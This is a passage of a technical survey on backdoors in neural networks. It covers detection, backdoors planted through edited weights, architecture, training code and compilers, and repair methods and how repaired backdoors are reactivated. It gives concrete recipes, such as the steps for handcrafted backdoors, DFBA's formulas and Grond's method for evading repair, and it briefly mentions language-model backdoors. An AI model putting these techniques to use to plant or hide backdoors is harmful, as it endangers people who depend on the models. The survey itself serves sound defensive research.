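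TED-LaST trains a separate outlier detector for each class and gives more weight to layers where images of that class clearly cluster together, apart from the rest. The F1 scores on CIFAR-10 rose to 93.7% and 92.9%. On traffic signs they were 96.7% and 98.0%, compared with 95.4% and 60.1% for TED.

These scores come from tests in which half of the 2,000 inputs had a trigger. The Adaptive-Blend result on CIFAR-10 corresponds to catching about 93% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagging about 6% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 had a trigger, there would be roughly 60 false alarms for every triggered input. The method also needs 200 clean images per class, or 8,600 for the 43 traffic-sign classes.

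Mo and colleagues also tested their detector on a new attack that adds "target mapping" to the methods of Adaptive-Blend. With target mapping, one trigger leads to different target classes depending on the class of the original image and, in one version, on the strength of the trigger. Against that version on CIFAR-10, TED had an F1 score of 76.4% and TED-LaST 87.9%. TED did better than it had against plain Adaptive-Blend, so the extra complexity did not clearly make the attack harder to detect.

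The new attack was also less stealthy in other ways. It used poison rates of around 8% and 10%, while Adaptive-Blend altered 0.6% of the training images. Its ASR was 84.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 78.8%, compared with 86.4% for a model with an ordinary patch backdoor in the same study. A victim who knew roughly how accurate the model should be might notice the problem.

### Who is ahead

Defenders currently have the advantage against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, the two attacks that Qi and colleagues published. Confusion training removes enough of the poison to disable both attacks, and TED-LaST catches most triggered inputs, though it leaves the backdoor in the model. But these results come from tests that each defense's inventors ran themselves, and they already knew about both attacks when they published the defense.

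There is much less evidence about attackers who know the new defenses. Confusion training assumes that a model can still learn the backdoor after losing its ordinary task, so a natural attack is to make the backdoor depend on that task. Qi and colleagues tried an existing attack in which the trigger moves each image from its own class to the next one. The filter caught 86.6% of the poison, and the ASR after retraining was 5.7%. They also tried rotating the image as the trigger, which adds no foreign pattern for the model to learn. The filter caught 83.6%, and the ASR was 7.2%. These are the lowest detection rates in their main tests, which suggests that such attacks have some promise. Neither attack was optimized against confusion training, and Qi and colleagues warned that their defense has no guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may follow.

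The target-mapping attack is even weaker evidence for TED-LaST. It combines known ways of hiding a backdoor, but includes nothing specifically designed to keep an input's ranks normal for its predicted class in the layers TED-LaST weights most heavily. SCAn was tested harder, with a month of optimization against its own score, and still failed once attackers tried a different approach.

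## 2021 to 2026: Backdoors placed through weights, architecture or training code

Data filters such as SPECTRE and confusion training look for poisoned examples, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without any by changing the finished weights, the network's design or the software that handles the model. The dataset is then the same with or without the attack, so a filter with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise an alarm in only 1% of attacks. Making the filter more sensitive to poison would not help.

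These attacks differ in what a defender must replace to remove the backdoor. Training new weights from scratch removes a backdoor stored in the weights, but not one built into the architecture or one that the training software or compiler inserts each time it runs.

### A narrow path through the weights

Large networks have many neurons that contribute little to their answers, and an attacker can turn a few of them into a path from the input to the output. The first neuron on the path responds to the trigger, the next ones amplify its signal, and the last one raises the score of the target class. Without the trigger, the path has little or no effect and the rest of the network works as before.

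Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built such paths by changing a trained model's weights directly. Their attacker could be a training service or someone who alters a published model. The attacker needs the weights and 50 to 250 clean samples, but not the training data. In simplified form, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker switches off neurons one at a time and measures accuracy on about 100 samples to find neurons that the network hardly needs.
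2. Among these, the attacker picks the ones that react most differently to clean and triggered inputs. The attacker then increases the weights leading to them until the two ranges of activation barely overlap.
3. The attacker lowers the neurons' biases so that clean inputs leave them close to zero.
4. The attacker connects the neurons to the target class with large weights.

The ASR was at least 96% on handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces, and clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. The work took a few minutes for simple networks and about an hour for the most complex one.

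The third step protects the backdoor from fine-tuning, because training on clean data barely changes the incoming weights of neurons that the data doesn't activate. Liu and colleagues could not rule out such an attack in 2018. After five passes of fine-tuning on the whole test set, the handcrafted backdoors still had an ASR of at least 88%.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, attacked models that were already running on a victim's device. (Qi and Xie also led the later work on Adaptive-Blend.) Their attacker only has to know the architecture, which is often a public design, and does not need to see the victim's weights. The attacker trains a separate network $s$, usually just one channel wide, to detect the trigger:

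$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[s(x)^2 + \lambda\,\big(s(T(x)) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $T$ adds the trigger and $a$ is a large number such as 20, so $s$ learns to output about 0 for clean images and about 20 for triggered ones. The attacker then overwrites one channel in each layer of the victim's model with this narrow network, cuts its connections to the other channels and connects its output to the target class. The same replacement works on every model with that architecture.

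On CIFAR-10, the narrow network took up less than 0.05% of a VGG-16 model. It typically gave an ASR of 100% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.24 points. MobileNet-V2, a smaller network with less capacity to spare, lost 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on ImageNet, which a victim would probably notice. The attack also worked on 75% of 28 photographs of real scenes that contained the trigger, though the version built for this reduced accuracy by about six points. Under the threat model, the attacker has only a small number of clean images, but the CIFAR-10 experiments trained the narrow network on the full training set.

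Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, needed no data at all. Their attack, DFBA, changes one neuron in each layer before the output layer. The first of these neurons looks only at the pixels that the trigger will cover. If $w_n$ is its weight for pixel $n$, the attacker makes the trigger pixel $\delta_n$ as bright as possible where the weight is positive and as dark as possible elsewhere. The attacker then sets the neuron's bias so that its output for an image $x$ is

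$$s_1(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda - \sum_n |w_n(x_n - \delta_n)|\Big)$$

The neuron outputs $\lambda$, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, when the image contains an exact copy of the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 16 pixels, all the weights have size 1 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If an ordinary image differs from the trigger by an average of 0.4 per pixel, the differences add up to 6.4, which is more than $\lambda$, so the output is 0. An ordinary image would activate the neuron only if its differences from the trigger added up to less than 0.1 across all 16 pixels.

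Each later neuron on the path multiplies the signal by $\gamma$. In a network with $L$ layers, the trigger therefore adds $\lambda\gamma^{L-1}$ to the target class's score and subtracts the same amount from the other classes' scores. Cao and colleagues chose $\gamma$ to make this amount 100. With five layers, $\gamma$ would be about 5.6.

DFBA had an ASR of 100% in all ten combinations of dataset and network tested. Only one clean test image across all ten activated the backdoor path. Editing a model took less than a second without a graphics card.

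| Attack | What the attacker needs | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted backdoor | The weights and 50 to 250 clean samples | 96% or more | Up to 3 points |
| Subnet replacement | The architecture, clean images and a way to overwrite weights | Above 99% | 0.2 to 13.6 points |
| DFBA | The weights | 100% | Up to 2.7 points |

### Defenses against edited weights

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by following the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. When Qi and colleagues put a backdoor into a CIFAR-10 model by poisoning, Neural Cleanse found the trigger, with a mask size below 5. When they used subnet replacement with the same trigger, it found only patches with a mask size above 40 that looked like birds, the target class. The narrow network's influence on the gradient was too small to guide the search. In DFBA,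 ordinary images do not activate the backdoor path, so the gradient through it is zero. Neural Cleanse detected none of the five DFBA models in one test.

Handcrafted backdoors were easier to find. Hong and colleagues evaded Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits mainly by using large triggers. With a 12-by-12-pixel checkerboard, Neural Cleanse detected at most 10% of models, and the attack success rate (ASR) was still above 98%. With a 4-by-4 pattern, the attacker had to reduce the ASR by 46% to evade detection.

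Fine-Pruning also failed against subnet replacement. It completely removed an ordinary poisoned backdoor, but the replaced subnet still had an ASR of 99% even when clean accuracy had fallen to 70%. The subnet's neurons in the layer that Fine-Pruning examines can be active on clean images, because only the subnet's final neuron has to stay inactive.

Cao and colleagues proved that some defenses cannot detect or remove DFBA, assuming that none of the defender's images activate the path. Deleting the path would then leave the model's outputs and gradients on those images unchanged, so a detector that uses only these outputs and gradients must give the same result for the backdoored model as for a clean one. Fine-tuning on those images cannot change the path because the gradients for its weights are zero. These results are much narrower than the cryptographic proofs of undetectability that Goldwasser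 and colleagues published in 2022, because they do not cover a defender who inspects the weights.

Such a defender might notice that DFBA sets many weights to exactly zero. Cao and colleagues replaced the zeros with small random numbers and kept an ASR of 100%, but this version no longer meets the conditions of the proof. The version that evades Fine-Pruning doesn't meet them either, because it lets clean images activate the path, though it still evaded the other defenses in experiments on handwritten digits.

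Cao and colleagues found that DFBA kept an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning and after Fine-Pruning. In an independent test, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 10% and Fine-Pruning reduced it to 0.03%, and that each lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Another defense, I-BAU, removed the backdoor in the original study but ruined the model, while in the independent test it left the ASR at 100%.

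The two teams used different networks and may have used different versions of the attack. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step even if its gradient is zero, and the proof does not account for this. Whatever the cause, the claim that fine-tuning cannot remove DFBA does not hold for all fine-tuning.

Run-time defenses are less affected by how the backdoor got into the model. When set to reject 10% of clean images, STRIP caught 89% of triggered images in a model with a replaced subnet and 82% in a poisoned one. It did much worse when the trigger was a faint picture or a photo filter. PatchCleanser covers different parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. It reduced the ASR of DFBA to the level of random guessing when the trigger was small. But the ASR returned to 100% when the trigger covered 1.9% of the image, or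 when the attacker put a small trigger in two places so that PatchCleanser could not cover both at once.

A defender can also look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program, that this works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

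DFBA's proof does not carry over directly to most language models. It depends on ReLU, an activation function that outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, while many language models use smoother functions whose outputs and gradients are only close to zero. Cao and colleagues left language models to future work. This limitation matters because attackers can also edit language models. *BadEdit* (2024) plants backdoors in them through model editing, a family of techniques that rewrite selected weights to change a model's answers to particular inputs.

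### Backdoors in the architecture

A network's computation graph describes its operations and how data flows between them. The weights are numbers that some of the operations use. Retraining replaces the weights but keeps the graph, so a backdoor built into the graph can survive.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that small changes to a model's architecture, using only common components, can create a backdoor. The attacker has to get the victim to use the altered design, for example by publishing it as open-source code. The finished model will have the backdoor even if the victim trains it from fresh weights on a completely different dataset.

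In a simplified form, the altered network computes its class scores as

$$f(x) = h_\theta(x) + B\,d(x)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the ordinary network with weights $\theta$. The added branch $d$ detects the trigger using fixed operations, with an output of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. $B$ is a fixed list of amounts to add to each class score. Training changes only $\theta$, and neither $B$ nor $d$ depends on it. If the training data contains no triggers, $d$ is always 0, so the branch does not affect the loss and the network has no reason to learn to counteract it. Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 8 points after retraining. If $B$ adds 20 points to the target class and nothing to the others, the trigger still changes the answer.

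Bober-Irizar and colleagues identified three requirements for an architectural backdoor, and this formula meets all of them. The branch has to connect the input to the output directly, because trainable layers in between could learn to ignore its signal. Ideally, it should work without trained weights. A targeted attack also needs an asymmetric component that treats the classes differently, since adding 20 to every score would not change which is highest. The attacker can choose only a position in the list of outputs, and the victim's new dataset determines which class that position stands for.

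*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a controlled test by Langford and colleagues. After the researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean ImageNet data, the architectural backdoor had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor fell below 2%.

The same requirements make the backdoor visible to someone who reads the graph. A branch from the input to the output that bypasses the trained layers is unusual, and the defender can find it without knowing the trigger. The defender also has much less to inspect in the graph than in the weights, since ResNet-18 has fewer than a hundred operations but 11.2 million weights.

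However, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed such a branch in a user study by Langford and colleagues. Many legitimate networks, including ResNets, have connections that skip layers, and automated design tools tend to add more of them. An attacker can also spread the detector over several layers so that no single part looks malicious. When the model is supposed to have a standard architecture, it is safer to build that architecture from trusted code and load only the weights into it. This excludes any extra branch, but not a backdoor in the weights.

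An altered graph can also do things that altered weights cannot. Online services often process requests from several users in one batch, and a normal network keeps those requests separate. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor lets one user read, replace or influence another user's output in the same batch. A test that measures only the ASR on single inputs would not detect this interference.

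### Backdoors in training code and compilers

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov introduced "blind" backdoors in 2020. The attacker alters the code that computes the loss, perhaps in an open-source library, and never sees the victim's data or finished model. During training, the altered code copies a batch of the victim's clean examples, gives the copies the trigger and the target label, and adds the model's error on them to the loss.

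The poisoned examples exist only in memory while the program runs, so an audit of the stored dataset would not find them. Retraining with the same code would restore the backdoor.

A blind backdoor is otherwise an ordinary trained backdoor, so trigger inversion, pruning or a run-time check might still work against it. But the attacker can add a penalty for detectability, as Tan and Shokri did when they controlled the training. Hong and colleagues cite later work in which attackers altered the training objective to evade defenses. Blind backdoors therefore let an attacker with no access to the training process do much of what an attacker who controls training can do, provided the victim runs the attacker's code.

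An attacker can insert a backdoor even later, when a compiler translates the finished model into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler usually converts the model into an intermediate representation first, which is a simplified version of the computation graph. ImpNet, which Childress and colleagues discuss in their survey, inserts a trigger detector and a hidden branch during compilation. The training data, training code, original architecture and weights can all be clean, and accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change.

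ImpNet responds only to a very specific binary pattern in the input. If the pattern fixes 64 bits, for instance, a random input has a chance of matching it of

$$2^{-64} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20}$$

An input that matches 63 of the bits has no more effect than one that matches none, so trigger inversion has no gradient to follow. Childress and colleagues conclude that a defender can find the trigger only by reverse-engineering the compiled machine code. A defender could instead run the uncompiled model alongside the compiled one and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. This would expose the backdoor when someone used the trigger, but at least double the computation.

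Software engineers have known about this kind of attack for decades. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The compiler's source code can then look clean while the compiled compiler still contains the backdoor.

### Code review, reproducible builds and signed weights

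Since these backdoors do not need to leave traces in the data, a defender has to check where the model and its software came from. Defenders commonly do this in three ways. In a code review, people read the source code. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the source code and confirm that the result is identical to the distributed program. A digital signature on a weights file shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since.

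| Where the backdoor enters | Code review | Reproducible builds | Signed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, before the publisher signs them | No | Only if others can repeat the training exactly | No |
| Weights file, after signing | No | No | Yes |
| Weights in memory, during loading | No | No | No |
| Architecture code | Yes, if the reviewer notices | No | No |
| Training code or compiler, in the source | Yes, if the reviewer notices | No | No |
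| Training code or compiler, in the distributed program only | No | Yes | No |

Users who check for the original publisher's signature would catch the attack that Cao and colleagues had in mind, in which someone downloads a public model, edits it and publishes the copy. A signature offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker, or if the publisher signs a model without knowing that a training library has put a backdoor in it.

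Signatures can fail to stop a backdoor even when the publisher is honest and the file is intact. In one version of subnet replacement, Qi and colleagues hijacked the functions that Windows and Linux use to read files, and swapped in the backdoor while the model was loading. The weights file on disk never changed, so its signature would still have been valid. Detecting this attack requires checking the whole software environment, including the libraries that load the model.

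Reproducible builds have a similar gap. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler to build the next version, they all get the same compromised program. Building the compiler with a second, independent compiler can expose the compromise.

Hong and colleagues doubted that any tool could reliably find backdoors in an arbitrary network. They compared the task to finding unknown malicious code in a compiled program, and noted that an attacker can change any of a network's millions of weights by any amount. They suggested that a company hired to train a model should instead supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Producing such proofs efficiently was not yet practical. Repeating the training to check the result is also difficult, because small differences in how hardware performs the calculations lead to different weights. Even a perfect proof would show only that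 the company used the agreed data, architecture and code, so the model could still contain a backdoor if one of those was already compromised.

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for a single organization to fully vet the public datasets and models it uses. They recommend combining provenance checks, careful data sourcing, run-time filtering and continuous monitoring, because none is sufficient alone.

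### Cases outside the laboratory

The work reviewed here includes no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using one of these backdoors against a real victim. The closest evidence comes from Protect AI's scanner, Guardian. According to Childress and colleagues, it examined 4.47 million versions of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues, covering all kinds of security problems, in 51,700 models. Some were graphs that resembled architectural backdoors, including one in a public model called SoccerTwos. As of the 2025 survey, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the suspicious branches, so they may be harmless.

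Childress and colleagues also list several supply-chain incidents. In December 2022, attackers hijacked a package used by test versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and in February 2024, researchers found models on Hugging Face that contained malware. Both incidents involved conventional malware rather than hidden behavior in a model's predictions. But an attacker who can replace a package that a training library depends on could also tamper with the loss calculation. The survey also lists architectural backdoors from a 2024 round of TrojAI, but those were test cases made for the program.

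## 2021 to 2025: Removed backdoors that came back in image models

Someone who downloads a model may have no way to check where it came from, but can try to repair it with a small set of clean images, as Fine-Pruning did in 2018. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four repair methods that lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of most backdoors to a few percent. In 2024, two teams found that they could often restore the backdoors in models repaired this way.

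### Four repair methods

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) noticed that small changes to a backdoored model's neurons can produce the backdoor behavior without any trigger. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down slightly, choosing the changes that most increased the error on clean images. After these changes, backdoored models made more mistakes than a clean model, and most of their wrong answers were the target class. The neurons most sensitive to the changes are therefore likely to carry the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, searches for values that keep the model accurate with and without the changes, and deletes the neurons with the lowest values. ResNet-18 has far fewer neurons (4,810) than weights, so 500 clean images are enough for the search. Across six attacks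 on CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the average ASR from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images to serve as a teacher. The original model then trains on the same images while matching the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds to each part of an image. With 5% of the clean training data, NAD lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning alone lowered it to 37.4%. However, the team chose a different weight for the attention-matching term for each attack, and a real defender does not know which attack they face.

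I-BAU, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step of I-BAU searches for a single change $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes the most errors when added to all $n$ clean images. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct labels despite $\delta$. Each update accounts for how the worst $\delta$ changes with the weights. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU does not assume that only a few classes are targets. After I-BAU, the ASR was 3% to 18% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would give about 10%, and at most about 5% on traffic signs.

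Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, investigated why ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors. A backdoored model already labels clean images correctly, so training on them barely changes its weights. Fine-tuning for 100 passes through 5% of the clean training data lowered the ASR of the Blend attack only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They also observed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have larger weights. Their method, FT-SAM, first shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the error, with bigger shifts for bigger weights. It then computes the correction at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This changes the backdoor neurons much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 95.7% to 2.5%, and clean accuracy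 rose slightly.

When Zhu and colleagues reran the older methods, I-BAU left an average ASR of 5.7%, but NAD left 23.7% and ANP 30.1%. Results for a single attack can vary even more between studies. ANP reduced the ASR of Blend on CIFAR-10 to 0.5% in the paper that introduced it, to 57.4% in this rerun and to 0.3% in a 2025 test by Xu and colleagues. All three teams used versions of ResNet-18, so the difference probably comes from details such as the poison rate, the clean data and the defense settings.

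### Measuring what remains after a repair

A repaired model may still contain most of the backdoor even when the original trigger no longer works. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tried to measure how much remains. Zhu and Wu had both worked on FT-SAM, one of the defenses they tested.

Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) compares the repaired model $D$ with the backdoored model $A$ it came from and with a clean model $C$. They first identify the neurons in $A$ whose activations change most when the trigger is present. They then run triggered images through all three models and measure how similarly these neurons respond, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ is the similarity between the clean and backdoored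 models, then over $N$ layers

$$\mathrm{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

A BEC of 0 means these neurons respond as they would in a clean model, and a BEC of 1 means the repair has not changed their response. If the repaired model's similarity to the backdoored model in one layer is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

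The BEC remained high in many models whose ASR was close to zero. It was relatively low after I-BAU, FT-SAM and the newer SAU, which all train the model against worst-case changes. It was high after FST, which resets the last layer before fine-tuning and so may disconnect the backdoor from the output without removing it from the earlier layers.

The BEC is a tool for researchers, because a defender has neither the trigger nor a clean counterpart of the model. It may overstate how much of the backdoor is left. The repaired model inherited its weights from the backdoored one, while the clean model did not, so some of the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models may come from those inherited weights.

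### Re-activation with a modified trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried to reactivate the backdoors in the repaired models. They left each model unchanged and searched for one small adjustment to the original trigger to use on all images. The adjustment could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. An attacker who has the model's weights can find it by following the gradient, and one who can only query the model can use random search. The random search was limited to 10,000 queries per image.

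The table shows the average ASR for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Before any defense, it was 98.3%.

| Defense | After repair | Re-activated using the weights | Re-activated using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

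An attacker without access to the repaired model can apply several known defenses to their own copies of the backdoored model and optimize the adjustment on those copies. This gave an average ASR of 80.6% against SAU and 70.3% against FST. The FT-SAM figures for this test are probably a copying error, because for every attack they match the I-BAU figures from the test with access to the weights.

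The re-activation results are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than the table suggests, because small changes to an image can also fool a clean model. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean CIFAR-10 models. When it used the weights, it succeeded on 85.0% of images in clean models and 93.9% in repaired ones. When it used queries, it succeeded on 57.0% in clean models and 59.9% in repaired ones. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore did not require a backdoor. The evidence that something survived the repair is better on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the attack using the weights succeeded on 39.8% of images in clean models and 71.0% in repaired ones.

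### Retuning

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how quickly a repaired model relearns its backdoor. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. For CIFAR-10, this set contained fewer than 25 poisoned images, compared with 2,500 in the original training set at a 5% poison rate. Clean models did not learn the backdoor from so few examples, so a repaired model that did must have kept part of the old one.

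Models repaired with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF all quickly relearned the backdoor during retuning. For ANP and FST, the attack success rate (ASR) recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. The exception was exact purification, in which the defender fine-tunes on images that have the real trigger and correct labels. On ResNet-18, its average ASR was 1.3% before retuning and 2.2% after. Real defenders do not have the trigger, but the result shows that a repair can withstand retuning.

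Retuning is more useful as a test than as an attack, since someone who can change a victim's weights could simply plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues therefore designed a second attack that changes only the input. A small generator network $\varphi$ learns to adjust each image so that the repaired model $f_D$ gives the same outputs as its retuned version $f_R$:

$$\min_\varphi\; S\big(f_R(x),\, f_D(x+\varphi(x))\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f_E(x+\varphi(x)),\,y\big)$$

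$S$ measures the difference between the two outputs. An early version without the second term also fooled clean models, the same problem Zhu, Liang and Wu encountered. The second term penalizes adjustments that fool $f_E$, the exactly purified model, which stands in for a clean one.

The attack raised the ASR by an average of 66.1 percentage points across the five repair methods. It had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger, so it is much better evidence that the backdoor survived. Min and colleagues call the attack "query-based", but the attacker needs the repaired model's weights to make the retuned copy used to prepare it. When they prepared the attack on a model repaired by one method and used it on models repaired by the others, the average ASR was 32.1%.

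To find out why exact purification held up better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored and repaired models:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_A + t\,W_D$$

The mixture of the two models is the backdoored model at $t=0$ and the repaired one at $t=1$. With the usual repair methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed near zero until the backdoored model's share reached about 80%. The usual methods had stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, which left models in which a little retuning could undo the repair.

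The team's repair method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is designed to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each step, it shifts the weights partway back toward the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger, and computes the correction there. It trains on clean images and on images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAM lowered the average ASR from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retuning raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retuning was 7.5%, though the paper's text gives a figure below 4.5% for all three datasets tested. PAM depends on the reconstructed trigger, so it may not work against a backdoor whose trigger BTI-DBF cannot reconstruct.

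### Twelve attacks against seventeen defenses

Researchers who develop attacks also overclaim. Many of their papers test a new attack mainly against the type of defense it was designed to evade. Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defenses, nine of which repair a model by pruning or fine-tuning it. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one of these nine. FT-SAM alone reduced the ASR to 24% or less for all 12 attacks, and to about 5% or less for ten of them.

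The table gives the ASR for some of these attacks and for Grond, the team's own attack. Narcissus uses correctly labeled poisoned images and a faint, optimized trigger.

| Attack | No defense | ANP | Fine-tuning | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 100% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
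| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 67.7% | 98.7% | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 49.2% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 24.0% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 80.1% |

WaNet and the input-aware attack had evaded Neural Cleanse, but ordinary fine-tuning on 1% of the training data removed both backdoors. The backdoor from the 2017 Blend attack, which uses a plainly visible trigger, survived the same fine-tuning almost intact. The original detection results for the newer attacks still stand, but these attacks are less of a threat because owners often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, even if they do not suspect a backdoor.

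Adaptive-Blend, designed to mix poisoned and clean representations, held up better. But Xu and colleagues used a poison rate of 5%, many times the original attack's, so this result does not show how well the attack would survive at the original rate.

To explain why so many attacks failed, Xu and colleagues measured how much the trigger changes each neuron's output. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, the trigger-activated change is

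$$\mathrm{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_l^{(k)}(x)-f_l^{(k)}(T(x))\big\|_2$$

where $D$ is a small set of clean images and $T$ adds the trigger. In the backdoored models, a few of the 512 neurons in a late layer had much higher values than the others. For each of ten attacks, the team could find a cutoff at which deleting the neurons with the highest values removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

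A defender cannot calculate TAC without the trigger, but these neurons also stand out in other ways. ANP targets neurons that are sensitive to small changes, FT-SAM acts most strongly on large weights, and CLP targets neurons that greatly amplify their input.

### How Grond spreads the backdoor

Grond requires the attacker to control training. The attacker uses a separate clean model to compute a faint pattern that pushes images toward the target class. They then add the pattern to some training images that already belong to that class, so the labels remain correct.

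The attacker then uses a defense during training, much as earlier attackers added a detector's signal to the loss. After every pass through the data, the program calculates an upper limit $\sigma_k$ on how much each neuron can amplify a change in its input. It replaces the weights of the most extreme neurons with the average weights of their layer:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \mathrm{mean}(\theta)\quad\text{if}\quad \sigma_k > \mathrm{mean}(\sigma)+u\cdot\mathrm{std}(\sigma)$$

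If the limits in a layer have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker sets $u$ to 3, any neuron with a limit above 3.5 loses its special role. If the backdoor relied on that neuron, the next pass has to rebuild it elsewhere. Repeating this throughout training spreads the backdoor over many neurons, none of which stands out. Xu and colleagues tried setting the weights to zero instead, but training did not converge.

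With 5% of the training data poisoned, Grond's ASR stayed at 80% or higher after each of the nine repair methods. With 0.5% poisoned, it stayed above 76%. The trigger is designed to resemble features of the target class, but a test on another network, InceptionNeXt, suggests that it does not fool every model. After FT-SAM, the same kind of trigger had an ASR of 92.0% in a model trained with the averaging step but only 2.4% in one trained without it.

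Grond also evaded most detectors. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 backdoored models at the higher poison rate and 1 of 20 at the lower one, while BTI-DBF flagged 3 of 20 at both rates. PAM would therefore probably have to rely on a poor reconstruction of the trigger.

Confusion training caught 2,499 of 2,500 Grond images at a poison rate of 5%. At 0.3%, it caught only 29 of 150 and wrongly flagged more than 6,300 clean images. Confusion training makes the model forget ordinary features, and Grond's trigger is made of those features. An attacker who controls only the training data could supply the same images but could not add the averaging step that protects the backdoor from repair.

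Xu and colleagues tried two adaptive defenses against Grond. Deleting the neurons with the highest TAC also damaged clean accuracy, and adding noise to the neurons left the ASR above 96% even when clean accuracy had fallen to 84%. A repair method they did not consider may still work.

### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

Distillation should remove a backdoor more thoroughly than fine-tuning, because the student can start with fresh weights and learn from clean images only. *INK* (2023) tested four ordinary backdoors in several distillation settings, and all four usually failed in the student. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found similar results for earlier backdoors in language models. The new attack in *INK*, however, had an ASR in the student that was similar to or higher than its ASR in the teacher. The backdoored teacher gives wrong answers for some of the distillation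 images, so the student learns from mislabeled data.

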